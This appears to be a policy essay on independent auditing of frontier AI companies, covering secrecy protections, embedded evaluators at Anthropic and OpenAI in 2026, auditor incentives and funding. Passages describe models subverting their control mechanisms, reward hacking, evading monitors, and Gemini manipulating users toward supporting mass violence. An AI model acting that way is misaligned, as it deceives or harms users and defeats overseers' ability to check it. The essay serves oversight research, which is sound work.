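Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who receives the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out parts of its design, including its size. An evaluator who studies the model's filters learns how to get around them, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers might also accidentally pass on technical know-how.

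Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk than auditors because developers regularly recruit from their competitors. This is probably true of know-how, but it is less reassuring about model weights, because every additional person or computer with access to them gives a thief another target.

Audits also take engineers' time to set up secure access and answer questions, and can delay a release. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. At that pace, a four-month AAL-2 audit that began on release day would end after the next model came out.

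Companies could avoid some of this delay by having auditors examine slower-changing things between releases. Gomez and colleagues judge that governance audits cost the least and stay valid the longest, while model audits cost the most and go out of date the fastest. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model approaches a dangerous threshold or relies on a new kind of safeguard. It makes sense to concentrate the expensive model audits on these cases, as long as the company isn't the only one deciding when a model is close to a threshold.

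#### Ways to protect secrets

The simplest way to protect a company's secrets is to have auditors work on site. The company can provide a reading room and a monitored laptop, and let nothing leave the building. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities, so on-site inspection can work even where secrecy matters greatly. An AI company could make this access permanent by embedding evaluators, as OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do in 2026.

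A developer can build an interface that lets remote auditors analyse the model's internals without copying its weights. The interface needs careful design, because some combinations of outputs would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over particular requests. Auditors could also write their tests on a mock model and submit them for the developer to run on the real one.

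Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private, because a company that sees them could train its next model on them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that any arrangement has to protect both sides' secrets. One method is to run the test inside a secure enclave, a sealed area of a chip that neither side can look into. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

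Splitting the audit among several teams limits how much any one person can leak. One team might see the training records and another the security plans. Companies use a similar method in mergers, where a "clean team" reads a rival's confidential files and stays out of decisions that could benefit from them. But specialists who see only their own part of the audit are more likely to miss problems that involve several parts. A lead auditor has to see enough of every team's evidence to notice, for example, that the safest model is stored on the least secure server.

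Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. This could save a lot of time, but a summary might leave out something important, and an auditor who never saw the original wouldn't know. If the company ran the summarising software, it would also control what evidence the auditor saw. A few vetted auditors could reduce both problems by comparing a random sample of summaries with the originals.

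Auditors need little of this technology to examine governance evidence. Law firms and accountants already read board minutes and interview staff under confidentiality agreements. A developer that isn't ready to give auditors access to its model's internals could still let them check how it made its release decisions.

### Why findings need expiry conditions

An accurate finding can become misleading as a system's configuration changes, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when the conditions behind them change. Those conditions include the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. A certificate might drop to a lower level instead of lapsing. AISI lists changes that should prompt new tests, including new tools, further training for a special purpose and longer input limits.

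Some of the changes happen outside the company. OpenAI notes that a model's performance depends on its "harness", the surrounding software that lets it use tools, keep track of information and recover from mistakes. If an outside programmer publishes a better harness, an old model may gain new abilities without its developer changing it. A finding therefore needs an end date as well as a list of conditions. The AAL-1 auditor in the example might limit its conclusion to the version tested, with the listed tools, for three months.

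Different findings would also need renewal at different times. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing governance and safety culture once or twice a year, examining training runs, releases and serious incidents when they happen, and monitoring the model's live behaviour automatically.

Deciding which changes are significant is hard, and the field has no agreed answer. If every edit to a model's standing instructions cancelled its certificate, few certificates would last a week, and customers would learn to ignore the cancellations. A looser rule could let a company add small features until the system was no longer the one that was audited.

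Someone also has to notice the change. Auditors may be able to detect new weights by comparing the statistical patterns in a model's answers with earlier ones, but researchers have done little work on detecting altered instructions or filters from outside. At AAL-1, the auditor would mostly have to rely on the company to report a change that ends its certificate.

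## What happened when AI companies let evaluators inside in 2026?

An auditor based inside an AI company can watch a model during training and question the people who alter it, so the auditor doesn't have to wait for the company to report a change. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders this kind of access. Within ten weeks they had announced agreements with at least five organisations, on very different terms.

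### Two visits before the pledges

From 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI let one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examine the system that monitors its own AI agents. The two could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

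The other visit followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) based *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt later described as often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. But they could tell readers that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. Without such a statement, readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the missing text is a trade secret or the main finding.

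### The pledges and the forum's conditions

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that all frontier developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, the evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to match him.

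The phrase "employee-like access" is broad. An employee can usually read colleagues' messages, ask someone on another team a question, and come across things nobody planned to show them.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed a letter on what such access should involve, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Among them were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and staff of METR and Transluce, who signed in a personal capacity. The letter cites posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as signs of support for embedding. It asks for at least:

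- evaluators that no frontier developer owns or governs, that have no other significant business with one, that keep full editorial control and that accept no payment contingent on their findings
- several evaluation organisations at each company, with different expertise and the freedom to publish their disagreements
- public methods, findings and terms of access, with time-limited redactions for a few reasons such as privacy, security and intellectual property, and unfiltered contact with the company's board
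- protection from lawsuits and loss of funding when findings are unflattering
- the access of a highly privileged employee, except to customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data, with candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff

The letter also cites AEF-1, the forum's standard for the minimum operating conditions of an outside evaluation, as an example of how to standardise such terms. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had already adopted it for some of their work. The new agreements use it mainly for disclosure. Transluce will use it to document its working conditions at OpenAI, so that readers can see how free the evaluators were.

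### Anthropic hires Accenture

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, on the day the letter appeared. Accenture will red-team Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access "comparable to an employee's", including direct conversations with staff and a view of decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models.

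Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That comes to $200 million a year each, about two and a half times the UK AI Security Institute's budget before its latest increase, though the money may also pay for work at other developers.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic was also talking to METR, which would use its own funds. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubt that METR is independent and point to its links with Anthropic employees and investors. METR replies that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it.

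Accenture's direct fee doesn't by itself break the letter's rule on payment, which covers only money that depends on the findings. Its other business is a bigger problem. The firm earns money by helping companies and governments deploy AI, and in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to large corporate customers. A damning report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. On its face, this arrangement breaks the letter's rule against other significant business with a developer.

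There is still a case for choosing a firm like Accenture. It is large enough to survive losing one client, while a small nonprofit that relied on fees might not be. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. The deal is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* quotes a promise to announce other evaluators within weeks. An evaluator without commercial ties could check Accenture's conclusions if Anthropic gave it the same access.

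### OpenAI dismisses three employees

Around the start of October, while still negotiating with its evaluators, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only orally and without details, that it fired him because of the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that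 he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that all three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It told the US public broadcaster NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that they had done so more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Its research leaders wrote of a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports that they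 also said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI kept the details private, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

Either way, the dispute matters for embedded evaluation because an employee whose job is to pass information to outsiders is easy to accuse of passing on too much, unless the company has written down what may be shared. The three warned that their dismissal was frightening former colleagues. In its letter, the forum asks for evaluators to be protected from retaliation, but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them.

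### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI named its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and linked the work to its commitments under the White House Accord. Three of the four, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, had tested AI models for years. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

| | Accenture (at Anthropic) | Apollo Research (at OpenAI) | METR (at OpenAI) | Transluce (at OpenAI) | Goodfire (at OpenAI) |
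|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Are the models aligned, and do the safeguards work? | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | What misbehaviour did the largest reinforcement-learning run produce, and do the monitors work? | Do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour? | What do a model's internals show during training? |
| Team | Led by Faculty | Six people | – | Staff whom OpenAI approves | Interpretability researchers |
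| Duration | – | Four months | – | Six weeks | – |
| Access | "Comparable to an employee's" | Selected models, training data, intervention records and monitoring systems | Saved versions of the model and records from one run | A few models with raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Model internals, through Goodfire's platform |
| Payment | Anthropic pays | – | METR says it takes no money from AI companies | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | – |
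| Staff contact | Direct | Approved staff; others on request | – | Approved researchers | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Redaction | – | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Confidential information | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
| Appeal | – | – | – | OpenAI's executives, then a board committee | – |

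Transluce set out its terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff were to start in early December, so they can't finish before mid-January 2027. They will review the tests OpenAI uses after a model's main training to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended).

OpenAI's own account of these tests shows what a reviewer might look for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about what they were expected to do in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore made these models look worse than they were, but still helped to rank models against each other. Transluce will have transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and can run some of its own tests on the same models.

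Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or directly to the committee. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

The public won't see results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce will have access to at least one. If that model deceived its users twice as often as the released ones, Transluce could tell the committee but could not publish the finding. This gap is serious because a company's staff may give an internal model more freedom than the models customers use would have, and outsiders have no other way to test it.

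#### What employees say

Under a separate limit, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo has independent evidence of it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team kept a training run going after a monitor had flagged a problem. Apollo could publish this if it found the decision in the records or if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

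The rule has some merit because employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip, and a formal confirmation is harder for a company to disown than a remark over lunch. But OpenAI decides whether to confirm an embarrassing statement, and a request for confirmation could reveal who made it, especially if only a few approved employees knew. After the October dismissals, that risk might lead an engineer to say nothing.

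### Apollo's four claims

Apollo is investigating subversion, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as a model undermining its own or its successors' alignment or control mechanisms. Instead of one overall verdict on the danger, it will test four claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them from OpenAI's announcement:

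1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims. To check the training claim, it can compare versions of the model saved at different points, look at the data and read the records of what OpenAI changed. If training rewarded a model for evading a monitor, these records might show it even if the finished model behaved well in tests. Apollo can test the claim about evaluations by attacking the model, and can use flagged incidents from OpenAI's own work to assess the claim about internal use.

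The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detectability. Suppose Apollo reads 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and finds no subversion. By the arithmetic for clean results, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 cases in a million sessions. That limit assumes Apollo would recognise every case it read. If half the cases left no visible sign, the limit would double to 0.2%.

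Testing the four claims separately shows readers which one fails and keeps three reassuring results from obscuring a bad one. A developer could respond to a failure on detectability by improving its monitors, whereas evidence that training had encouraged subversion might require it to retrain the model. Under this wording, two honest testers could still disagree about whether an evaluation that found nothing was "strong". The claims also don't cover dangers such as criminals misusing the model or thieves copying its weights.

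### How the agreements compare with the forum's conditions

Transluce comes closest to meeting the letter's conditions on independence. It takes no payment and keeps editorial control, although OpenAI approves its team and could decline the follow-up that both sides want in early 2027. METR's funding policy gives it similar protection. METR will also set its own priorities within the chosen training run, which matters because a company that picks every question can avoid the awkward ones.

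Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI, including on training that discourages scheming. This doesn't break the letter's rules and probably helps Apollo understand the systems. It also means Apollo may be judging methods it helped develop or test.

Goodfire least resembles an independent evaluator, since its work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's own researchers find and fix problems. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report from The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Even if its work makes the models safer, though, it will give the public less assurance than an assessment written for outsiders.

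OpenAI does well on the letter's call for several evaluators with different expertise, but its publication terms are mixed. Apollo and Transluce can both explain how redactions affected their conclusions, which the researchers in the summer review of the monitoring system could not do. But Transluce's terms let OpenAI request the removal of "other non-public information" as well as intellectual property. Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so this clause is much broader than the letter's short list of reasons for removal. The ban on publishing results for internal-only models also goes beyond what the letter allows.

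AEF-1 will make these differences easier to judge once Transluce publishes its disclosure. An honest disclosure can still describe poor conditions, so the use of AEF-1 does not prove that the evaluators had enough freedom.

Accenture's agreement is the only one of the five that promises the access the letter asks for, and Anthropic was still working out the details. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Accenture, which has the clearest commercial conflict, has therefore been promised broader access than evaluators with better claims to independence have.

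### Is this employee-like access?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that no assessor at OpenAI could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An evaluator who can only request documents has to know or guess that they exist, and Von Arx argued in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

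Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retract quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the limits it describes come from the announcements.

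OpenAI replied that no standard exists for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims under review.

That last point is fair. Transluce doesn't need every Slack message to judge whether a test detects deception, and narrow access is often enough to answer a narrow question. The companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors. OpenAI's protocols include "cool-off periods", which presumably address that risk.

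The argument about standards is weaker. Anthropic also said no standards existed, yet it promised access comparable to an employee's. The forum had published its conditions two months before OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI had a list to start from. The lack of a standard might explain uncertainty over details such as redaction deadlines, but not why OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised.

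The narrower access also limits which promises anyone can check. Amodei's proposal included verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models and safeguards, so they probably won't show whether managers followed the company's own rules when approving a release. Under the AI Assurance Levels, Apollo's access to training records goes beyond a limited audit, but a moderate audit would also need decision records and interviews across departments.

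Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but concludes that the pilots don't fulfil Altman's pledge. Both judgements seem right. Comparing Transluce's promised list of refused requests with the terms of the 2027 follow-up should help show whether access is deepening.

### Google's test inside a sealed enclave

Google tried a way to protect secrets without having evaluators work inside the company. In August, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model on unused questions from a safety test suite (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Google and AVERI first approved the code that would run. Google's encrypted model weights and AVERI's encrypted questions then went into a secure enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran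 a separate evaluation with its own private questions.

Unlike the earlier enclave trials on small systems, the Google test showed that the method can work on a proprietary product. It is a good way to check how a particular model answers a fixed set of questions, but an evaluator who wanted to know why Google released that model would still need documents and interviews.

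## Does it matter who pays the evaluator?

Anthropic pays Accenture for its embedded evaluation, while METR and Transluce take no fee for theirs at OpenAI. There is little direct evidence on whether such differences change what AI evaluators report. The strongest evidence comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where four economists changed the terms on which auditors worked and then measured how often they reported truthfully.

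### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution control board. The factory chose and paid the auditor, though under rules that looked strict. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the board could withdraw the firm's certification for an inaccurate report.

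*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, according to auditors and factories, an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

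The researchers worked with the board and studied all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
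- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, the fund paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles. When the colleges repeated the measurements, 59% of the readings were over the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below it, where a false reading would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

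The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on recruiting more honest auditors. Some cheating continued. Under the new rules, 39% of particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

Plants under the new rules also became cleaner, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which the board punishes most severely. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard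 deviations. They had good reasons to believe those readings were genuine, but the evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on honesty.

The experiment can't show which change had the largest effect, because the same plants received all of them. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some would work alone. An auditor who was backchecked but not randomly assigned would still gain business from a reputation for leniency. A plant could still offer a side payment for a good report if auditors were paid more but not backchecked. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of sampling would still be tempted to invent the numbers.

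Some weaker evidence suggests that accuracy pay helped. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, with no similar jump at the other plants. But every plant under the new rules got it at the same time, so something else that happened then could have contributed. The researchers also raised the money for the central fund themselves. They didn't test whether an industry would keep paying into such a fund, or what would happen if the fund's managers wanted lenient reports.

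### What sways auditors and rating agencies

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory itself paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when one of them had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male. The researchers didn't assign payers or auditors at random, so some of these differences may come from the factories. For example, factories that pay for their own audits might have better conditions. But the finding on repeat visits raises a concern about embedded evaluation, where evaluators learn more by staying longer but may also grow fonder of the people they are checking.

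Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies and banks that issued bonds usually paid for the ratings and could look for an agency that would give them a good one. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists warns that AI audits could repeat this mistake.

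Rating shopping can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one rating grade. If the issuer publishes only the highest of the three ratings, the published rating will be too high by about 0.85 of a grade on average. A developer could get the same effect by commissioning three evaluations and quoting only the most favorable. Requiring the developer to disclose every evaluation it commissions, including unfinished ones, would remove much of this advantage without changing who pays.

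Some agencies probably also biased their judgements. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang on one agency, whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated them. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an issuer-paid agency's ratings with an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

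Griffin and Tang's result may not apply to other agencies. In Strobl and Xia's comparison, the two agencies might have used different methods, although this wouldn't easily explain why the gap between their ratings grew with the money involved. The studies also can't show how much of the crisis came from biased ratings, because an honest agency with a poor model of the housing market would have made serious mistakes too.

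Reform left issuers paying the agencies that rate them. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront, which made it less attractive to approach several agencies and pay only for the best result. UL similarly protected its testers by charging manufacturers whether they passed or failed. But issuers could still choose which agency to approach next time.

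### When honesty pays

A short formula captures the incentive. For an evaluator that cares only about money, honesty pays when

*p* × *L* > *q* × *V*

Here *p* is the chance that someone catches a false report, *L* is the evaluator's loss if that happens, *q* is the added chance that the evaluator loses the client by reporting honestly, and *V* is the value of the client's future business.

Suppose an evaluator expects $4 million in future fees from a developer, and an honest but damaging report would raise the chance of losing them by 25 percentage points. The expected cost of honesty is $1 million. If the evaluator lied and someone found out, it would lose $10 million of other business, but the chance of this is only 5%. The expected cost of lying is therefore $500,000, half the expected cost of honesty.

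There are several ways to reverse this result:

- If another laboratory repeats a random 20% of evaluations and catches three-quarters of the false reports it checks, *p* rises to 15% and the expected cost of lying to $1.5 million.
- If an outside body assigns evaluators and *q* falls to 5 percentage points, the expected cost of honesty falls to $200,000.
- If the penalty for lying rises to $25 million, the expected cost of lying becomes $1.25 million.

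Commercial ties, however, increase the incentive to report falsely. If the same developer also gives the evaluator $6 million of consulting work, *V* is $10 million and the expected cost of honesty is $2.5 million. With the original *L*, someone would have to catch more than a quarter of false reports to make honesty more profitable. A rule that covered only audit fees would not address most of this incentive.

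The Gujarat auditors already faced a large potential loss, *L*, on paper, because the board could end their business. But the board distrusted the reports so much that it reviewed most of them as a formality. Without repeat measurements, the chance of being caught, *p*, stayed low, so the penalty did little to deter false reports.

If only events could expose false reports about catastrophic risk, *p* would also be close to zero. An evaluator that wrongly reports that a model can't help with a biological weapon may never be contradicted, because most models will never contribute to an attack, whatever their capabilities. Backchecks would have to catch these false reports instead. The developer would need to keep the tested version available, and another evaluator would need the same access to it.

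Repeating an automated test can be cheap. AISI spent roughly $2,000 on tokens for a dozen attacks on its hardened network. Interpreting a disagreement between two results is harder than it was in Gujarat, where auditors and backcheckers used the same standard procedures. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel notes that moving from a single model to a system of several agents adds many more sources of variation. The results of two honest laboratories might then differ by more than a dishonest laboratory would need to distort its own. Backchecks should therefore start with tests whose normal variation is already known.

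The formula also treats bias as a deliberate choice. Psychologists and economists led by Max Bazerman have argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial even when they try. Inventing a pollution reading is deliberate, which may be why financial incentives and backchecks worked so well against it. AI evaluations leave more room for judgement. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how it treated cheating, so an evaluator that wanted to please OpenAI could have preferred one number without feeling dishonest. Choosing the scoring rule before seeing the results would do more to prevent this kind of bias than changing who pays the evaluator would.

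#### Access is also a form of payment

An evaluator that charges no fee can still have a lot to lose, so *V* can be large. METR's *Featured Research* notes that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access and tokens. Without access to unreleased models, METR couldn't do much of its most valuable work.

Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise their access to future models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her remark is second-hand and doesn't identify a softened report, but it describes a pressure that philanthropic funding can't remove, because donors can't make a developer grant access.

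### How much money the field has

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The increase is large even compared with METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), which estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Donors may pay the commitments over several years, so the total isn't an annual budget.

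METR's staff has grown more slowly than its funding. It had 20 employees in early 2024, when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it, and about 30 in April 2026, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). In October it still had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

Commercial evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on professional work, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026. According to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*, the company raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million and says its revenue has grown eightfold compared with all of 2025. In *Series A* (2026), its chief executive, Krishnan, argues that investors have put trillions into building AI and comparatively little into measuring it. In *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), partners at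 Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that led the funding round, point to demand from users who want to know whether a model is improving at the work they need done.

Selling such tests may become a good business, but it won't necessarily pay for tests of catastrophic risk. A law firm has much more reason to pay for a comparison of how well models read contracts than for a study of whether they would help someone make a nerve agent. Venture investors in a testing company also expect rapid growth, and may hold shares in the developers whose models it tests.

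### Seven ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to direct fees but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

| Arrangement | Support for it | New dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fees from the developer | Anthropic, as a quick way to start | The client, including its future business |
| Philanthropy | METR and its donors | Donors' interests and continued goodwill |
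| Pooled industry money | Anthropic, for the long term; Siegel-Singh | The fund's managers and largest contributors |
| Compulsory levy | An option in Brundage and colleagues' list | Whoever sets the rate and spends the money |
| Payment by insurers | Brundage and colleagues, as especially worth study | The limits and exclusions of insurance policies |
| Random assignment | The Gujarat results, as part of a package | The body that runs the draw |
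| Public funding | Anthropic, for the long term | Ministers, legislators and annual budgets |

**Direct fees** from developers let evaluations start without waiting for a new institution, and they put the cost on the company that creates the risk. They most threaten the independence of a small evaluator with few clients. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that an assessor can come to rely on regular contracts from one developer. Capping the share of an evaluator's income that comes from any one developer would reduce the problem, but the cap would be hard to meet with only a few frontier developers. Long contracts with fees fixed in advance would help more, if the developer couldn't cancel over a finding it disliked.

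**Philanthropy** paid for much of the nonprofit field's growth. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of donors that includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, committed about $38 million to METR and the research institute RAND for joint work on evaluations (RAND, 2024). To limit conflicts of interest, METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

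Donor funding can also let an evaluator publish findings that a developer may not welcome. According to the grant-maker Founders Pledge, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini refused a direct request to persuade users to support mass violence but would still manipulate them into supporting it. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge funds FAR.AI and was arguing for supporting it, so it had reason to choose a flattering example.

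Reliance on one donor creates its own risk. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and builds difficult tests, lists on its *Funders* page a grant of about $22.7 million from one philanthropy, Coefficient Giving. Even without interfering in a report, a donor can influence the field by choosing which risks to fund work on. Brundage and colleagues found that assessments using non-public information concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The interests of donors, developers and governments may partly explain this focus.

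**Pooled industry money** would stop a company from punishing its evaluator by withholding a fee. But the companies might share an interest in mild evaluations. Like the utilities that fund INPO, they would want to prevent a disaster at the weakest company, but they might not want to pay for research that supports stricter regulation of everyone. The fund would need managers whom the developers can't dismiss, and a rule that a company can't cut its contribution after a bad report.

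A **levy** is a compulsory charge on companies that goes into a shared fund. A hypothetical levy of 0.1% on $100 billion of annual industry revenue would raise $100 million a year, more than METR secured in commitments over six months of fundraising. An independent body could spend the money on expensive tests that no single client wants and that an industry body might leave out.

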